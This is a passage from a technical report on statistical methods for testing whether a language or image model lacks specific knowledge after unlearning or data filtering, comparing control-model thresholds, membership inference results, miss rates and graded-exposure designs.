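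UDS separated the two pools better than the other 19 scores compared. Its AUC was 0.971, which means it put about 26 of 900 pairs in the wrong order. If scores are normally distributed, as assumed before, a midway threshold would misclassify 9% of each pool. Lee and colleagues put the best cut-off at 0.77. UDS also tracks partial exposure. Models with 1 billion parameters scored 0.153 when they had not been exposed to 10% of the target facts, and 0.496 when they had not been exposed to 50%.

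The other three scores based on internal activations or weights varied widely. The logit lens, which feeds activations from each layer into the exposed model's output layer to see which words they make most likely, had an AUC of 0.927. The AUC was 0.712 for a score based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the weights are to particular data, and 0.648 for CKA, which puts roughly 317 pairs in the wrong order.

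That last figure should lower confidence in the verdicts on the unlearned image classifiers, most of which rest on CKA. However, removing a tenth of all training images probably changes a small classifier more than 400 questions change a language model, and CKA did respond to exposure in the classifiers. The original model's CKA with the controls on airplanes was 0.580, far below the controls' interval. In the language models, CKA mostly responded to other differences in training. A CKA value outside the controls' range is weak evidence of knowledge until the tester has shown that exposed and never-exposed models differ in CKA.

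UDS works because all the models are fine-tuned copies of one Llama and still use roughly the same coordinates. Activations from a separate pretraining run would be in different coordinates, and patching them in would almost certainly ruin the answer even if the other model had the knowledge. In an absence test, every model from another run would therefore appear to lack the knowledge. The same problem can occur on a smaller scale within one family of models. For one question put to an unlearned model, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 and UDS gave 0.209. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had shifted the activations so that the fixed output layer could no longer decode them, while the later layers of the exposed model still could.

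Every UDS value also depends on the one never-exposed model that supplies Δ_l^control. That model scores exactly 1 because it is compared with itself. Repeating the calculation with a second and third reference model would show how much of the result is specific to the first, and would take little compute for models of this size.

### Thousands of reference models

Privacy researchers have trained far larger populations. A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The strongest attacks compare the model with reference models that did or did not train on that document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues pretrained more than 4,000 such reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025).

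Each model trained on a random half of a fixed collection of web pages. With 128 reference models, any given page is therefore in the training data of about 64 and missing from that of the other 64. The attack, called LiRA, takes the prediction loss on the page in every reference model and fits one normal distribution to the losses of each group. It then compares how well the two distributions explain the loss f(x) of the tested model:

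Λ(x) = p_in(f(x)) / p_out(f(x))

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the model trained on page x. The tested model also trained on a random half of the collection, so for any page it has not seen, the 64 never-exposed models are exchangeable with it by design. None of the unlearning studies has this property. Because the models come from separate pretraining runs, their losses vary with initial weights and data order as well as with the rest of the training data.

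Adding reference models at first improved the AUC for distinguishing pages that the model trained on from pages that it did not. On a 140-million-parameter model, going from one reference to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from eight to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, to 0.678. Doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. More references give a better estimate of where each group lies, but they can't separate groups that overlap, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 with any number of references.

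The choice of method mattered more with only a few reference models. With four, RMIA, a rival attack that also compares the page with other pages, had an AUC of 0.643, while LiRA had 0.594. With 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658. Hayes and colleagues also tried both attacks on a 10-million-parameter model using only references that had not been trained on the page, as a tester with controls but no exposed models would have to do. RMIA did better than LiRA there, although the two had performed about equally when references trained on the page were also available.

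Verdicts on single pages were unstable. The researchers trained 128 models on random halves of 16.8 million pages and used each in turn as the tested model. For pages that the tested model had trained on, the probability that LiRA gave to the correct verdict averaged 0.543, and its standard deviation across tested models for a given page averaged 0.143. If these probabilities were normally distributed, LiRA would give the wrong verdict on a page with average figures for about 38% of the models that had trained on it. Benchmark answers vary similarly, so one model's reply is a poor guide to the reply of a model trained with another seed.

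Even LiRA's most confident classifications were often wrong. Of the 1,000 pages it marked most strongly as training data for the 140-million-parameter model, 287 were not in the training data. That is a false-positive rate of only 0.004% out of roughly 7 million pages that the model had not seen. But the low rate is of little use, because the same 1,000 pages included only 713 of the 7 million that the model had seen.

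Hayes and colleagues also repeated one set of attacks 16 times at each model size with new seeds. The share of training pages that the attack found varied more for larger models and at stricter thresholds. At one size, the AUC was similar for every tested model, but the attack failed almost completely against one of them at low false-positive rates. An absence test also needs a strict threshold, so a stable AUC is not enough to show that its threshold will behave the same way on the next model.

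These results are weak partly because a page that a model sees only once leaves little trace. Repetition quickly makes a page easier to detect. For a model trained on about 524,000 pages, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass through the data to 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13. A dangerous subject would normally appear in many documents, so testing for it should be easier than testing for one page. Showing that a page was in the training data also doesn't show that the model knows its contents. When the researchers checked whether the model could reproduce the pages that LiRA had correctly identified, even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

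### Which false-positive rates these populations can support

If the controls are exchangeable with the tested model, a never-exposed model will outscore all n of them with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). This gives the lowest false-positive rate that each population could have certified without assumptions about the shape of the distribution:

| Population | Never-exposed controls for one test | Lowest false-positive rate |
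|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers without airplanes | 10 | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuned Llama models, counting every checkpoint | 30 | 3.2% |
| The same models, counting fine-tuning runs | 15 | 6.3% |
| Small pretrained language models, for one web page | about 64 | 1.5% |
| The same, with 256 reference models | about 128 | 0.8% |

The ten never-exposed image classifiers were too few to establish a false-positive rate as low as 5%. The unlearned models mostly scored so far outside these controls' range that chance is an unlikely explanation, but justifying a lower rate than ten controls allow requires an assumption about how the scores of never-exposed models are distributed. Yong and colleagues also used six measures, and if a tester flags a model for exceeding all the controls on any one of them, the false-positive rate could be as high as 55%.

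For the Llama pools, a 5% rate is achievable only if all 30 checkpoints count as separate controls, which they probably don't. Even then, the rate would apply only to a tested model whose data variant and learning rate came from the same mix. The researchers did not set their thresholds above the highest control, so those thresholds don't guarantee any particular rate. For knowledge that a model would pick up in pretraining, all 30 models count as a single control because they share one pretraining run, and a single control can't guarantee a rate below 50%.

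Of the populations here, only the reference models for membership inference could have been used to certify 5%, or even 2%, across separate pretraining runs. The 256 references would have been just enough to certify 1%. Using the full 4,000 would not have lowered the figure much further, because they differ in size and training data and can't all serve as controls for the same model.

Hayes and colleagues report results at much lower false-positive rates, but those rates are measured across web pages for one model. With millions of unseen pages to count, even a rate of one in a million is measurable. An absence test concerns one subject, so the relevant rate is the share of never-exposed models that would fail, which can be measured only with more models. Hayes and colleagues describe calibrating the false-positive rate in real use as an unresolved problem, because it requires data or cooperation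 from the parties involved, such as the model's developer. An outside tester who can't train on the developer's data can't produce controls that are exchangeable with the developer's model.

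## Setting the threshold and counting the controls it needs

A developer who can train exchangeable controls still has to turn their scores into a threshold, and the false-positive rate depends on the method used. Three standard statistical rules differ in what they assume about the scores and how strong a guarantee they give. Each rule uses one score from each of n independent controls.

### The highest control as threshold

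The rank rule sets the threshold at the highest control score. With n controls, its false-positive rate is at most 1/(n + 1), the same bound already applied to the published populations. If the tested model also lacks the knowledge, it and the controls make up n + 1 never-exposed models, and exchangeability makes each equally likely to score highest. Guaranteeing a false-positive rate of at most 5% takes 19 controls, and guaranteeing 1% takes 99. Three controls guarantee only a rate of at most 25%.

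Nothing in this argument depends on the shape of the distribution or on what the score measures. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use the same idea to turn the output of any outlier detector into a p-value. With high scores counting as suspicious, it is

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the tested model) / (n + 1)

If two of 19 controls match or beat the tested model, p is 3/20, or 15%. The test requires only that the reference cases and an ordinary new case be exchangeable, a condition *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states for outlier tests in general.

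With more controls, the tester can set the threshold at a lower rank. The second-highest of 39 controls also gives 5%, because a never-exposed model has a 2 in 40 chance of finishing in the top two. This requires about twice as many controls, but one odd control can no longer set the threshold by itself.

### A bound for normally distributed scores

A tester with fewer than 19 controls can reach 5% only by assuming something about the distribution of scores, usually that it is normal.

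Let x̄ be the average of the control scores and s their standard deviation. A new never-exposed model will differ from x̄ partly through its own luck, which has variance σ², and partly because x̄ is itself off by some luck in the controls, which has variance σ²/n. The difference therefore has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The tester doesn't know σ and has to use s instead, which replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For a false-positive rate α, the threshold is

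x̄ + t_{n−1, 1−α} × s × √(1 + 1/n)

This is called a prediction bound. At 5%, the multiplier of s is 3.37 with three controls, 2.34 with five, 1.92 with ten and 1.77 with twenty. At 1%, the multipliers for the same numbers of controls are 8.04, 4.10, 2.96 and 2.60. At least two controls are needed, because a standard deviation can't be calculated from one. With two, the 5% multiplier is 7.73.

The threshold x̄ + 1.645s, which many people would use instead, gives a false-positive rate above 5% when the mean and standard deviation are estimated from a few controls. The multiplier 1.645 gives 5% for a normal distribution only if its true mean and standard deviation are known. With estimates, the rate is 14.5% for three controls, 10.4% for five, 7.6% for ten and 6.2% for twenty. The relative error is larger for stricter limits. A tester who aims for 1% with x̄ + 2.326s will get 9.1% with three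 controls and 5.0% with five.

Most of the error comes from s, which is usually too small when n is small. With three controls, s is below the true standard deviation 63% of the time. The t distribution corrects for this exactly if the scores are normally distributed, but three or five scores are far too few to check whether they are. The prediction bound therefore gets by with fewer controls only by assuming normality, and the fewer the controls, the more the bound depends on that assumption.

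### Why these rates hold only on average

The 5% in both rules is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have trained. *Beyond Validity* (2026), a study of conformal outlier tests, notes that the rank guarantee does not apply to the particular reference sample used.

Under the rank rule, the true false-positive rate varies from one set of controls to another. Once the controls are trained and the threshold is fixed, this rate is the share of never-exposed models that would score above the threshold. It exceeds r only if none of the n controls scored in the top fraction r of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With 19 controls, the true rate is above 5% for 38% of control sets and above 10% for 14% of them. It is below 3.6% for half of all sets, and the average over all sets is 5%.

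The prediction bound behaves the same way. With three controls and normally distributed scores, the true rate is above 5% for about 22% of control sets and above 20% for about 8%. In those sets, the three controls happened to score low, close together, or both.

Whether an average guarantee is good enough depends on how the controls will be used. If many developers each train their own controls and test one model, 5% of the models that lack the knowledge will fail, which may be all that a regulator cares about. But a company is more likely to pay for one set of controls and test every new version of its model against it. If that set gives too low a threshold, properly filtered models will keep failing. Bates and colleagues describe nearly the same case, where a company buys one expensive reference dataset and keeps using it. In their experiments, the average guarantee could fail systematically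 for a large fraction of people with "unlucky" reference data.

Testing different models against the same controls also makes their verdicts correlated. Bates and colleagues prove that when two ordinary cases are tested against the same n reference cases, their p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), as do pass-or-fail verdicts based on those p-values. The correlation is about 0.05 with 19 controls and 0.2 with three.

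The correlation raises the false alarm rate when someone combines results. Suppose a developer tests a family of filtered models and pools the p-values with Fisher's method, which assumes independent tests, to see whether any model has the knowledge. If there are three times as many tested models as controls, and large numbers of both, a nominal 5% test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

### A bound with a stated confidence

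A tolerance bound guards against unlucky controls. The usual version gives 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is within the limit, which means that at most one control set in twenty gives a threshold that is too low.

The highest control can serve as a tolerance bound if there are enough controls. For a 5% limit, the threshold is too low only if every control falls in the lower 95% of the distribution, and the probability of that is 0.95ⁿ. This has to be 0.05 or less, so

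n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

and the tester needs 59 controls. For a 1% limit the same calculation with 0.99 gives 299. Using the second-highest control instead raises the numbers to 93 and 473.

If scores are normal, the tester can again use x̄ + ks with fewer controls, but with a larger k. The true rate stays within the limit α when x̄ + ks is at least μ + zσ, where μ is the true mean and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Requiring this in 95% of control sets gives

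k = t′_{n−1, 0.95}(z√n) / √n

where t′ is the 95th percentile of the noncentral t distribution, a version of Student's t shifted by z√n. Published tables save the tester this calculation. For three controls, *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* lists a k of 7.655 for a 5% limit and 10.552 for a 1% limit. Much of that is the price of confidence. At 75% confidence, the 5% value for three controls is only 3.152, slightly less than the prediction bound's multiplier.

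The table compares the rules. The columns for 3, 5, 10 and 20 controls show how many times s each rule adds to the controls' average.

| Rule | False-positive limit | Limit holds | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Fewest controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank rule | 5% | on average | none | none | none | highest control | 19 |
| Rank rule | 1% | on average | none | none | none | none | 99 |
| Prediction bound, normal scores | 5% | on average | 3.37 | 2.34 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 2 |
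| Prediction bound, normal scores | 1% | on average | 8.04 | 4.10 | 2.96 | 2.60 | 2 |
| Tolerance bound, any distribution | 5% | with 95% confidence | none | none | none | none | 59 |
| Tolerance bound, any distribution | 1% | with 95% confidence | none | none | none | none | 299 |
| Tolerance bound, normal scores | 5% | with 95% confidence | 7.66 | 4.20 | 2.91 | 2.40 | 2 |
| Tolerance bound, normal scores | 1% | with 95% confidence | 10.55 | 5.74 | 3.98 | 3.30 | 2 |

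The *Deep Ignorance* scores can illustrate these multipliers, although nobody has measured the spread between seeds for those models. Suppose three never-exposed controls average 35% on the 868 cleaned questions, with a standard deviation of one point. For a 5% limit, the 1.645 shortcut puts the threshold at 36.6%, the prediction bound at 38.4% and the tolerance bound at 42.7%. The model with the lenient filter scored 38.02%, so it fails under the shortcut and passes under the other two. With ten controls and the same average and spread, the prediction bound falls to 36.9% and the tolerance bound to 37.9%, so the model fails under both.

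A 1% tolerance bound from three controls would be 45.6%, so even the unfiltered model, at 43.20%, would pass. The bound limits false positives as intended, but it is too loose to be a useful test here.

Statisticians in other fields don't always think the extra confidence is worth the drawbacks. In groundwater monitoring, an inspector compares wells near a waste site with clean background wells. The US Environmental Protection Agency's manual for this, *Unified Guidance* (2009), does not generally recommend tolerance limits for formal regulatory decisions, and concentrates on prediction limits, control charts and confidence intervals. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* also reports that the stronger guarantee typically reduces the chance of detecting real outliers. For a single test of one model, the prediction bound or the rank rule is probably the sensible choice. The case for a tolerance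 bound is much better when a developer will reuse the controls for years, which also makes it easier to justify training more of them.

### One threshold for many layers, probes and prompts

So far we have assumed one score per model, but a tester may train a probe on each of 24 layers, or try dozens of prompts, and report the knowledge as present if any attempt finds it. If each of 24 layers had its own threshold with a 5% false-positive rate, and the layers were independent, 71% of never-exposed models would exceed at least one threshold. Real layers are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but the tester wouldn't know by how much.

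Groundwater inspectors have the same problem because they test for several contaminants in several wells. EPA recommends a limit of 10% on the false-positive rate for a whole site at each evaluation. It also notes that US rules require a rate of at least 5% for each contaminant when inspectors use analysis of variance, a common test. With independent tests for three contaminants at 5% each, the rate for the site would be 14%.

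The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted overall rate by the number of scores. It is safe however the scores are correlated, but with the rank rule it requires an impractical number of controls. For 24 scores and an overall rate of 5%, each score would need a rate of 0.21%, which requires 479 controls.

Taking the maximum requires far fewer controls. The tester computes all 24 scores for every control, keeps each control's highest, and sets the threshold from those n maxima. The tester then compares the tested model's highest score with that threshold. Nineteen controls are again enough for a 5% false-positive rate, because the maximum gives each model a single score. If the models were exchangeable beforehand, they remain so after the tester applies the same calculation to each, so the correlation between layers needs no separate correction. For the ten image classifiers trained without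 airplanes, taking the maximum over the six measures would reduce the possible false-positive rate from 55% to 9.1%.

Taking the maximum raises the threshold. If the scores from the 24 layers were independent and normal, and the tester knew their true mean and spread, the 5% threshold would rise from 1.645 to 2.86 standard deviations above the single-layer mean. A tester should therefore leave out layers and prompts that have little chance of finding anything, since each one makes real knowledge a bit harder to detect.

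A few details can spoil the guarantee:

- Every attempt counts, including prompts that the tester tried and dropped. If a team keeps inventing prompts for the tested model until one works, it has to run the same search, with the same rule for stopping, from scratch on every control. Reusing the prompts it found for the tested model isn't enough, because those prompts were optimised for that model and will tend to score lower on the controls.
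- The tester can't use the controls to tune the score and then treat them as fresh. Choosing the layer on which the controls score lowest, for example, would make the threshold too low. Bates and colleagues keep separate data for building the score and for setting the threshold. With 20 controls split in half, that leaves ten for the threshold, and the rank rule can then guarantee only 9.1%.
- Scores on different scales need adjusting before anyone takes a maximum, or the layer with the highest or noisiest scores will decide everything.

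The natural adjustment, subtracting the controls' average for each layer and dividing by their standard deviation, treats the tested model differently from the controls. Each control contributes to that average and standard deviation, which limits how far above the average it can be. With n controls, the limit is (n − 1)/√n standard deviations, which is 1.15 for three controls and 1.79 for five. This limit applies on every layer, and so also to the maximum over layers. The tested model has no such limit, so it will exceed the controls far too often. One solution is to calculate the averages and standard deviations from all n + 1 models, including the tested one, so that every model is treated the same way. Another is to calculate them from a separate set of models.

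Maxima also tend to have a longer upper tail than single scores, which makes both bounds for normal scores less reliable but does not affect the rank rule.

### One patient and a few healthy controls

Neuropsychologists often need to know whether one patient's score is abnormally low compared with a small group of healthy people. Apart from the direction, this is the same problem as comparing one model with a few never-exposed controls. They used to convert the patient's score into a number of standard deviations from the controls' average and look that up in a table for the normal distribution, which is the 1.645 shortcut again. In 1998, Crawford and Howell proposed using

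t = (x − x̄) / (s √((n + 1)/n))

with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where x is the patient's score. Since (n + 1)/n equals 1 + 1/n, this is the prediction bound solved for t.

The method also estimates the share of the healthy population that would score lower than the patient. In an absence test, it would estimate the share of never-exposed models that would score higher than the tested model. For a model two standard deviations above the average of five controls, the estimate is 7.1%, compared with 2.3% from the normal table. Reporting this estimate with the verdict would let readers see how close the result was to the threshold.

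The choice of t-test affects the false-positive rate. In *Single case research in neuropsychology*, Crawford and Garthwaite examined five t-based methods for comparing one case with controls. Three were the same method, and its false-positive rate was even worse than the normal table's. The other two were Crawford and Howell's method and a prediction interval.

An ordinary one-sample t-test can produce such an error. It tests whether the population average differs from a fixed number, so using the patient's score as that number ignores the variation between individuals. With ten controls and a nominal rate of 5%, the test would flag about 30% of healthy people. For language models, it would test whether the tested model differs from the average never-exposed model, but nearly every never-exposed model differs from that average.

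*Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a 2026 study of people with lifelong difficulty recognising faces, still used Crawford and Howell's method. It compared each participant with younger controls, older controls and both groups combined, and got the same classifications each time. But the method assumes that scores are normally distributed. In simulations for *Testing for a deficit in single case studies* (2006), skewed and heavy-tailed distributions raised its false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to as much as 9.96%, compared with 14.31% for the normal table.

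### Blank samples in clinical chemistry

Clinical chemists set a similar threshold when they decide how small an amount of a substance a blood test can detect. They run the test on blank samples, which contain none of the substance but still produce some signal. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, give the standard formula for the highest result to expect from a blank:

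limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

This shortcut fails with three controls. It works in chemistry because laboratories can easily measure many blanks. Armbruster and Pry recommend 60 measurements for a manufacturer establishing the limit and 20 for a laboratory checking it. If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, the real false-positive rate is 5.4% with 60 and 6.2% with 20, which is close enough to 5% for most purposes. Others have since applied the formula to smaller samples. *Analytical Validation and Preliminary Clinical Evaluation of Plasma Carboxylesterase 1*, a 2026 paper on a blood test for fatty liver, used it with 16 blanks, for which the rate would be 6.6%. That is still much closer to 5% than a tester would get with three or five control models.

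The official protocol, the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute's *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures*, also allows methods that don't assume a normal distribution. *Analytical validation of an ultrasensitive multiplexed immunoassay for blood-based biomarkers*, another 2026 paper, followed the protocol by ranking 60 blank measurements for each batch of reagents and taking the 95th percentile. By the rank rule, a threshold set at the third-highest of 60 independent measurements has a false-positive rate of 3/61, or 4.9%.

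Those 60 measurements, though, came from only four blank samples, each measured five times in each of three runs. A chemist can defend this because a blank contains none of the substance and most of the variation comes from the measurement itself. But control models differ from one another, so the rank rule could still guarantee no better than 20% with 60 scores from four models.

Armbruster and Pry say that manufacturers should use at least two instruments and two batches of reagents, so that the limit reflects the variation users will meet. This part of the chemists' practice carries over best to language models, where the equivalent is to repeat the pretraining run.

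## The risk of missing knowledge that is there

The prediction bound keeps the false-positive rate at the chosen level however few controls the tester has. *Recovery from Adolescent Anorexia Nervosa and Associations with Diurnal Patterns*, which compared one patient's stress hormones with those of matched controls, counts this as a strength of Crawford and Howell's version of the test. But a small control group still leads to more misses, because the threshold has to be so high that a model can have the knowledge and score below it.

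A score below the threshold is therefore evidence of absence only if a model with the knowledge would probably have scored above it. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that does not meet this condition on one dataset. Habbati and colleagues made image classifiers unlearn one class at a time, then tested how much of the class was still recoverable from the activations using five example images. On CIFAR-10, recovery was about 93% for the unlearned models and 41.5% for models retrained without the class. On CIFAR-100, it was 25.5% to 27.4% for the unlearned models, 25.5% for the retrained ones and 22.4% for an untrained network, so the score there is hardly affected by anything a network has learned. Habbati and colleagues warn against reading the similar scores of the unlearned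 and retrained models as successful unlearning.

### How the miss rate depends on the number of controls

Suppose that exposed models score δ standard deviations higher on average than never-exposed ones, and that both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. With n controls and a prediction bound at false-positive rate α, the chance of catching an exposed model is

P(T > t_{n−1, 1−α})

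where T follows the noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a shift of δ/√(1 + 1/n). The miss rate is one minus this. The table gives the separation δ at which the test catches half of the exposed models, and the miss rate when the separation is three standard deviations.

| Controls | Half caught, 5% threshold | Half caught, 1% threshold | Miss rate at δ = 3, 5% threshold | Miss rate at δ = 3, 1% threshold |
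|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 47% | 86% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 27% | 68% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 16% | 46% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 12% | 35% |
| unlimited | 1.6 | 2.3 | 9% | 25% |

The fourth and fifth controls help most, especially at 1%. Each new control makes little difference beyond about ten at 5%, or twenty at 1%. The remaining misses come from the overlap between the two groups, which adding controls cannot remove.

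Chemists use the same minimum separation to define a test's limit of detection. *Statistical characterization of multiple-reaction monitoring mass spectrometry (MRM-MS) assays for quantitative proteomics* sets the limit at 3.29 standard deviations of the blank for 5% false positives and 5% misses. This figure adds 1.645 for each type of error and assumes the chemist knows the standard deviation. A tester who must estimate it from controls needs a separation of about 6.4 standard deviations with three controls, 4.5 with five, 3.7 with ten and 3.5 with twenty.

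Once there are enough controls, only a better score, for example from stronger elicitation or more questions, can reduce misses further.

The rank rule loses little sensitivity by comparison, provided that the tester has the resources to run enough controls. If scores are normally distributed, a threshold at the highest of 19 control scores detects half of the exposed models when their mean score is about 1.8 standard deviations above the control mean.

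All these figures are averages over many possible sets of controls, and chance variation in the scores of one set can matter as much as the number of controls in it. Three controls that score 33%, 34% and 35% give a 5% threshold of 37.4%. If the third had scored 38% instead, the threshold would be 6.5 points higher, at 43.9%, because the higher score increases both the average and the estimated spread.

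### A worked example at 1%

The two filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained average 34.3% on the 868 cleaned questions, and the unfiltered model scores 43.2%. Suppose that 34.3% is the average of a set of never-exposed controls, and assume a standard deviation between runs of 1.6 points, roughly what independent changes in the answers would produce. The gap of 8.9 points would then be 5.6 standard deviations.

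| Controls | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 1% | Average miss rate at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 47.2% | 62% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 40.9% | 17% |
| 10 | 37.4% | 39.0% | 2% |
| 20 | 37.1% | 38.5% | under 1% |

The thresholds assume that the controls have a standard deviation of exactly 1.6 points. With three controls at the 1% level, the fully exposed model falls four points short of the threshold, so the test wrongly classes it as lacking the knowledge. With five controls, the test detects the knowledge. The last column allows for the estimated spread to vary between sets of controls, in which case even five controls would miss a fully exposed model about one time in six.

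The result depends heavily on the assumed spread. Earlier comparisons with other benchmarks suggested anything from 0.6 to 2.6 points. With a spread of 0.6 points and three controls, the 1% threshold would be 39.1% and the test would detect the model's knowledge, but with a spread of 2.6 points and five controls, the threshold would be 45.0% and the test would miss it.

A fully exposed model is also the easiest kind to detect. A filter that leaks will produce a partly exposed model, such as the lenient-filter model, which scored 38.02%. If such models average 38.02%, they are only 2.3 standard deviations above the controls. A 5% threshold would detect them about 39% of the time with three controls and 75% of the time with unlimited controls.

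### *No Safe Dose*

An experiment with image generators tests these calculations on real models. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 8 million images, varying the share of unsafe ones (nudity, violence, weapons and so on). They generated 10,000 images from each model, mostly with prompts meant to provoke unsafe output, and counted how many an automatic classifier judged unsafe. An absence test needs the same design, although this experiment measures behaviour more than knowledge.

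The model trained with unsafe images filtered out still produced them 16.6% of the time. Unsafe images that the filter missed explain little of this, because the rate fell only to 13.6% when the researchers removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged. They suspect that the model can combine safe parts into unsafe images.

For some of the models the researchers repeated the training with a second seed. These are the rates on a common sample of 4,000 prompts:

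| Unsafe share of training images | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| 0.6% | 18.4% | not trained |
| 1.21% | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| 9.6% | 25.4% | 25.8% |

The rate rises at every step and the seeds agree closely, but two seeds can agree by luck, so the 18.4% from the model with 0.6% unsafe images is not a clear sign of exposure. In another set of runs, Friedrich and colleagues trained five seeds at 0% and five at 1.21%, and generated 10,000 images from each model five times. The never-exposed models averaged 14.5%, 17.2%, 18.4%, 19.1% and 19.3%, so 18.4% is well within their range.

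The five exposed models averaged between 21.6% and 22.0%, higher than any never-exposed model. Yet all five fall below the 5% prediction bound from the five controls, which is 22.3%, so they pass as lacking the knowledge. They pass because one control scored only 14.5%. Without it, the threshold would be 21.0% and the test would catch all five. An unusually low control makes the test more lenient because it widens the estimated spread by more than it lowers the average. Using the highest control as the threshold would also catch all five exposed models, but with five controls, this method can guarantee only that the false-positive rate is at most 17%.

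The published table of these runs seems to contain a copying error, because its first row and first column have the same numbers for both kinds of model. Without that row and column, the threshold is 22.8%, and the exposed models still pass.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude from non-overlapping confidence intervals that unsafe training data raises the unsafe rate. Their intervals treat 25 measurements from five models as independent. The conclusion still holds if each model counts as one observation, because the interval for the never-exposed average widens only to between 15.3% and 20.1%, which is below the rates of the exposed models. Showing that two groups differ on average takes much less evidence than deciding which group one model belongs to.

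In the same study, the never-exposed models varied far more than the exposed ones, with a total standard deviation of 2.68 points against 0.65. A tester who estimated the spread from exposed models, perhaps because they were easier to get, would set the threshold much too low. On 1,000 harmless prompts, all the models produced about 1% unsafe images, with 1.2% for the never-exposed model and 0.5% for the one with 9.6% unsafe training data. A test with only harmless prompts would have passed every model, however many controls it used.

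### Graded exposure

Graded exposure means training models on several known amounts of the target material to find the smallest amount that a test can detect. The tester sets the threshold as usual, from control models that were never trained on the material, then looks for the smallest amount at which exposed models reliably score above it.

In *No Safe Dose*, the threshold of 22.3% misses the models with 1.21% unsafe images. It catches the single models trained with 5% and 9.6%, which scored 25.5% and 26.4%. The limit therefore probably lies between 1.21% and 5%. Friedrich and colleagues also fitted a curve to their results:

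q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

where p is the unsafe share of the training data and q the unsafe share of the output, both in percent. The curve reaches 22.3% at a dose of about 1.4%, where a model would have roughly an even chance of exceeding the threshold. It has four parameters and rests on seven models, so this is a rough figure.

Medical laboratories do the same with spiked samples. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* reports 120 measurements of sputum without the target substance (blanks) and 120 of sputum with a small known amount added. The blanks set the threshold, and the limit of detection is that threshold plus 1.645 times the standard deviation of the low-dose samples. A sample containing the substance at this limit is therefore missed about 5% of the time.

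Language models have been harder to study this way because each dose normally requires its own pretraining run. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Hubble* by putting many doses into one run. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and randomly chose whether each text would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The smallest detectable dose depended on the score. For Wikipedia passages in an 8-billion-parameter model, the difference in prediction loss was significant at 4 copies, while a test of exact recall needed 16.

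Memorisation also depended on the model and its training. The larger model memorised texts from fewer copies, and both sizes memorised less when the same copies were spread through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable trace at the end. A model can therefore be exposed to material without learning it, so a tester who wants to estimate the miss rate should check that the exposed models learned the material.

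The drawback of putting all the doses in one run is that they share a single seed. Such a run shows how the score rises with dose, but not how much the curve would change with another seed.

The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that knowledge can appear abruptly as its share of the training data grows. If so, a tester can't safely interpolate between a dose with no effect and a dose with a large one. It is unclear whether to measure the dose as a share or a count. Friedrich and colleagues found that the share mattered, because the same 96,000 unsafe images raised the rate much more among 1 million images than among 8 million. But Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite research on data poisoning in which the number of harmful documents needed stayed roughly constant as models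 and datasets grew. It is safest to train the graded models at the same size and on the same amount of data as the tested model.

### How many exposed models to train

Running the test on one exposed model is a useful check, but a weak estimate of the miss rate. If the test catches all of k independent exposed models, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k):

| Exposed models, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
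|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A single miss makes the requirement stricter. Showing a miss rate below 10% then takes 46 exposed models instead of 29.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed reduces these numbers, as it does for controls. The tester can then apply the tolerance bound from below. If the average score of five exposed models is at least 4.2 of their own standard deviations above the threshold, the miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. With three exposed models, the average must be at least 7.7 standard deviations above the threshold.

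The exposed models also have to match the exposure the tester is worried about. Catching 59 models trained on every available virology paper would be almost no evidence that the test can catch a model whose filter let through one paper in fifty. If the tester can afford only a few exposed models, it is probably best to train them with the smallest exposure that would matter, since a test that catches those should catch heavier exposure too.

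### Turning "not detected" into a bounded claim

Even with a known miss rate, "below the threshold" is an awkward result to report, because a worse test makes it easier to obtain. With an equivalence margin, the tester chooses the largest acceptable effect of exposure before testing, and can claim that the knowledge is absent only after showing that the effect is smaller, which is harder to do with a noisy test.

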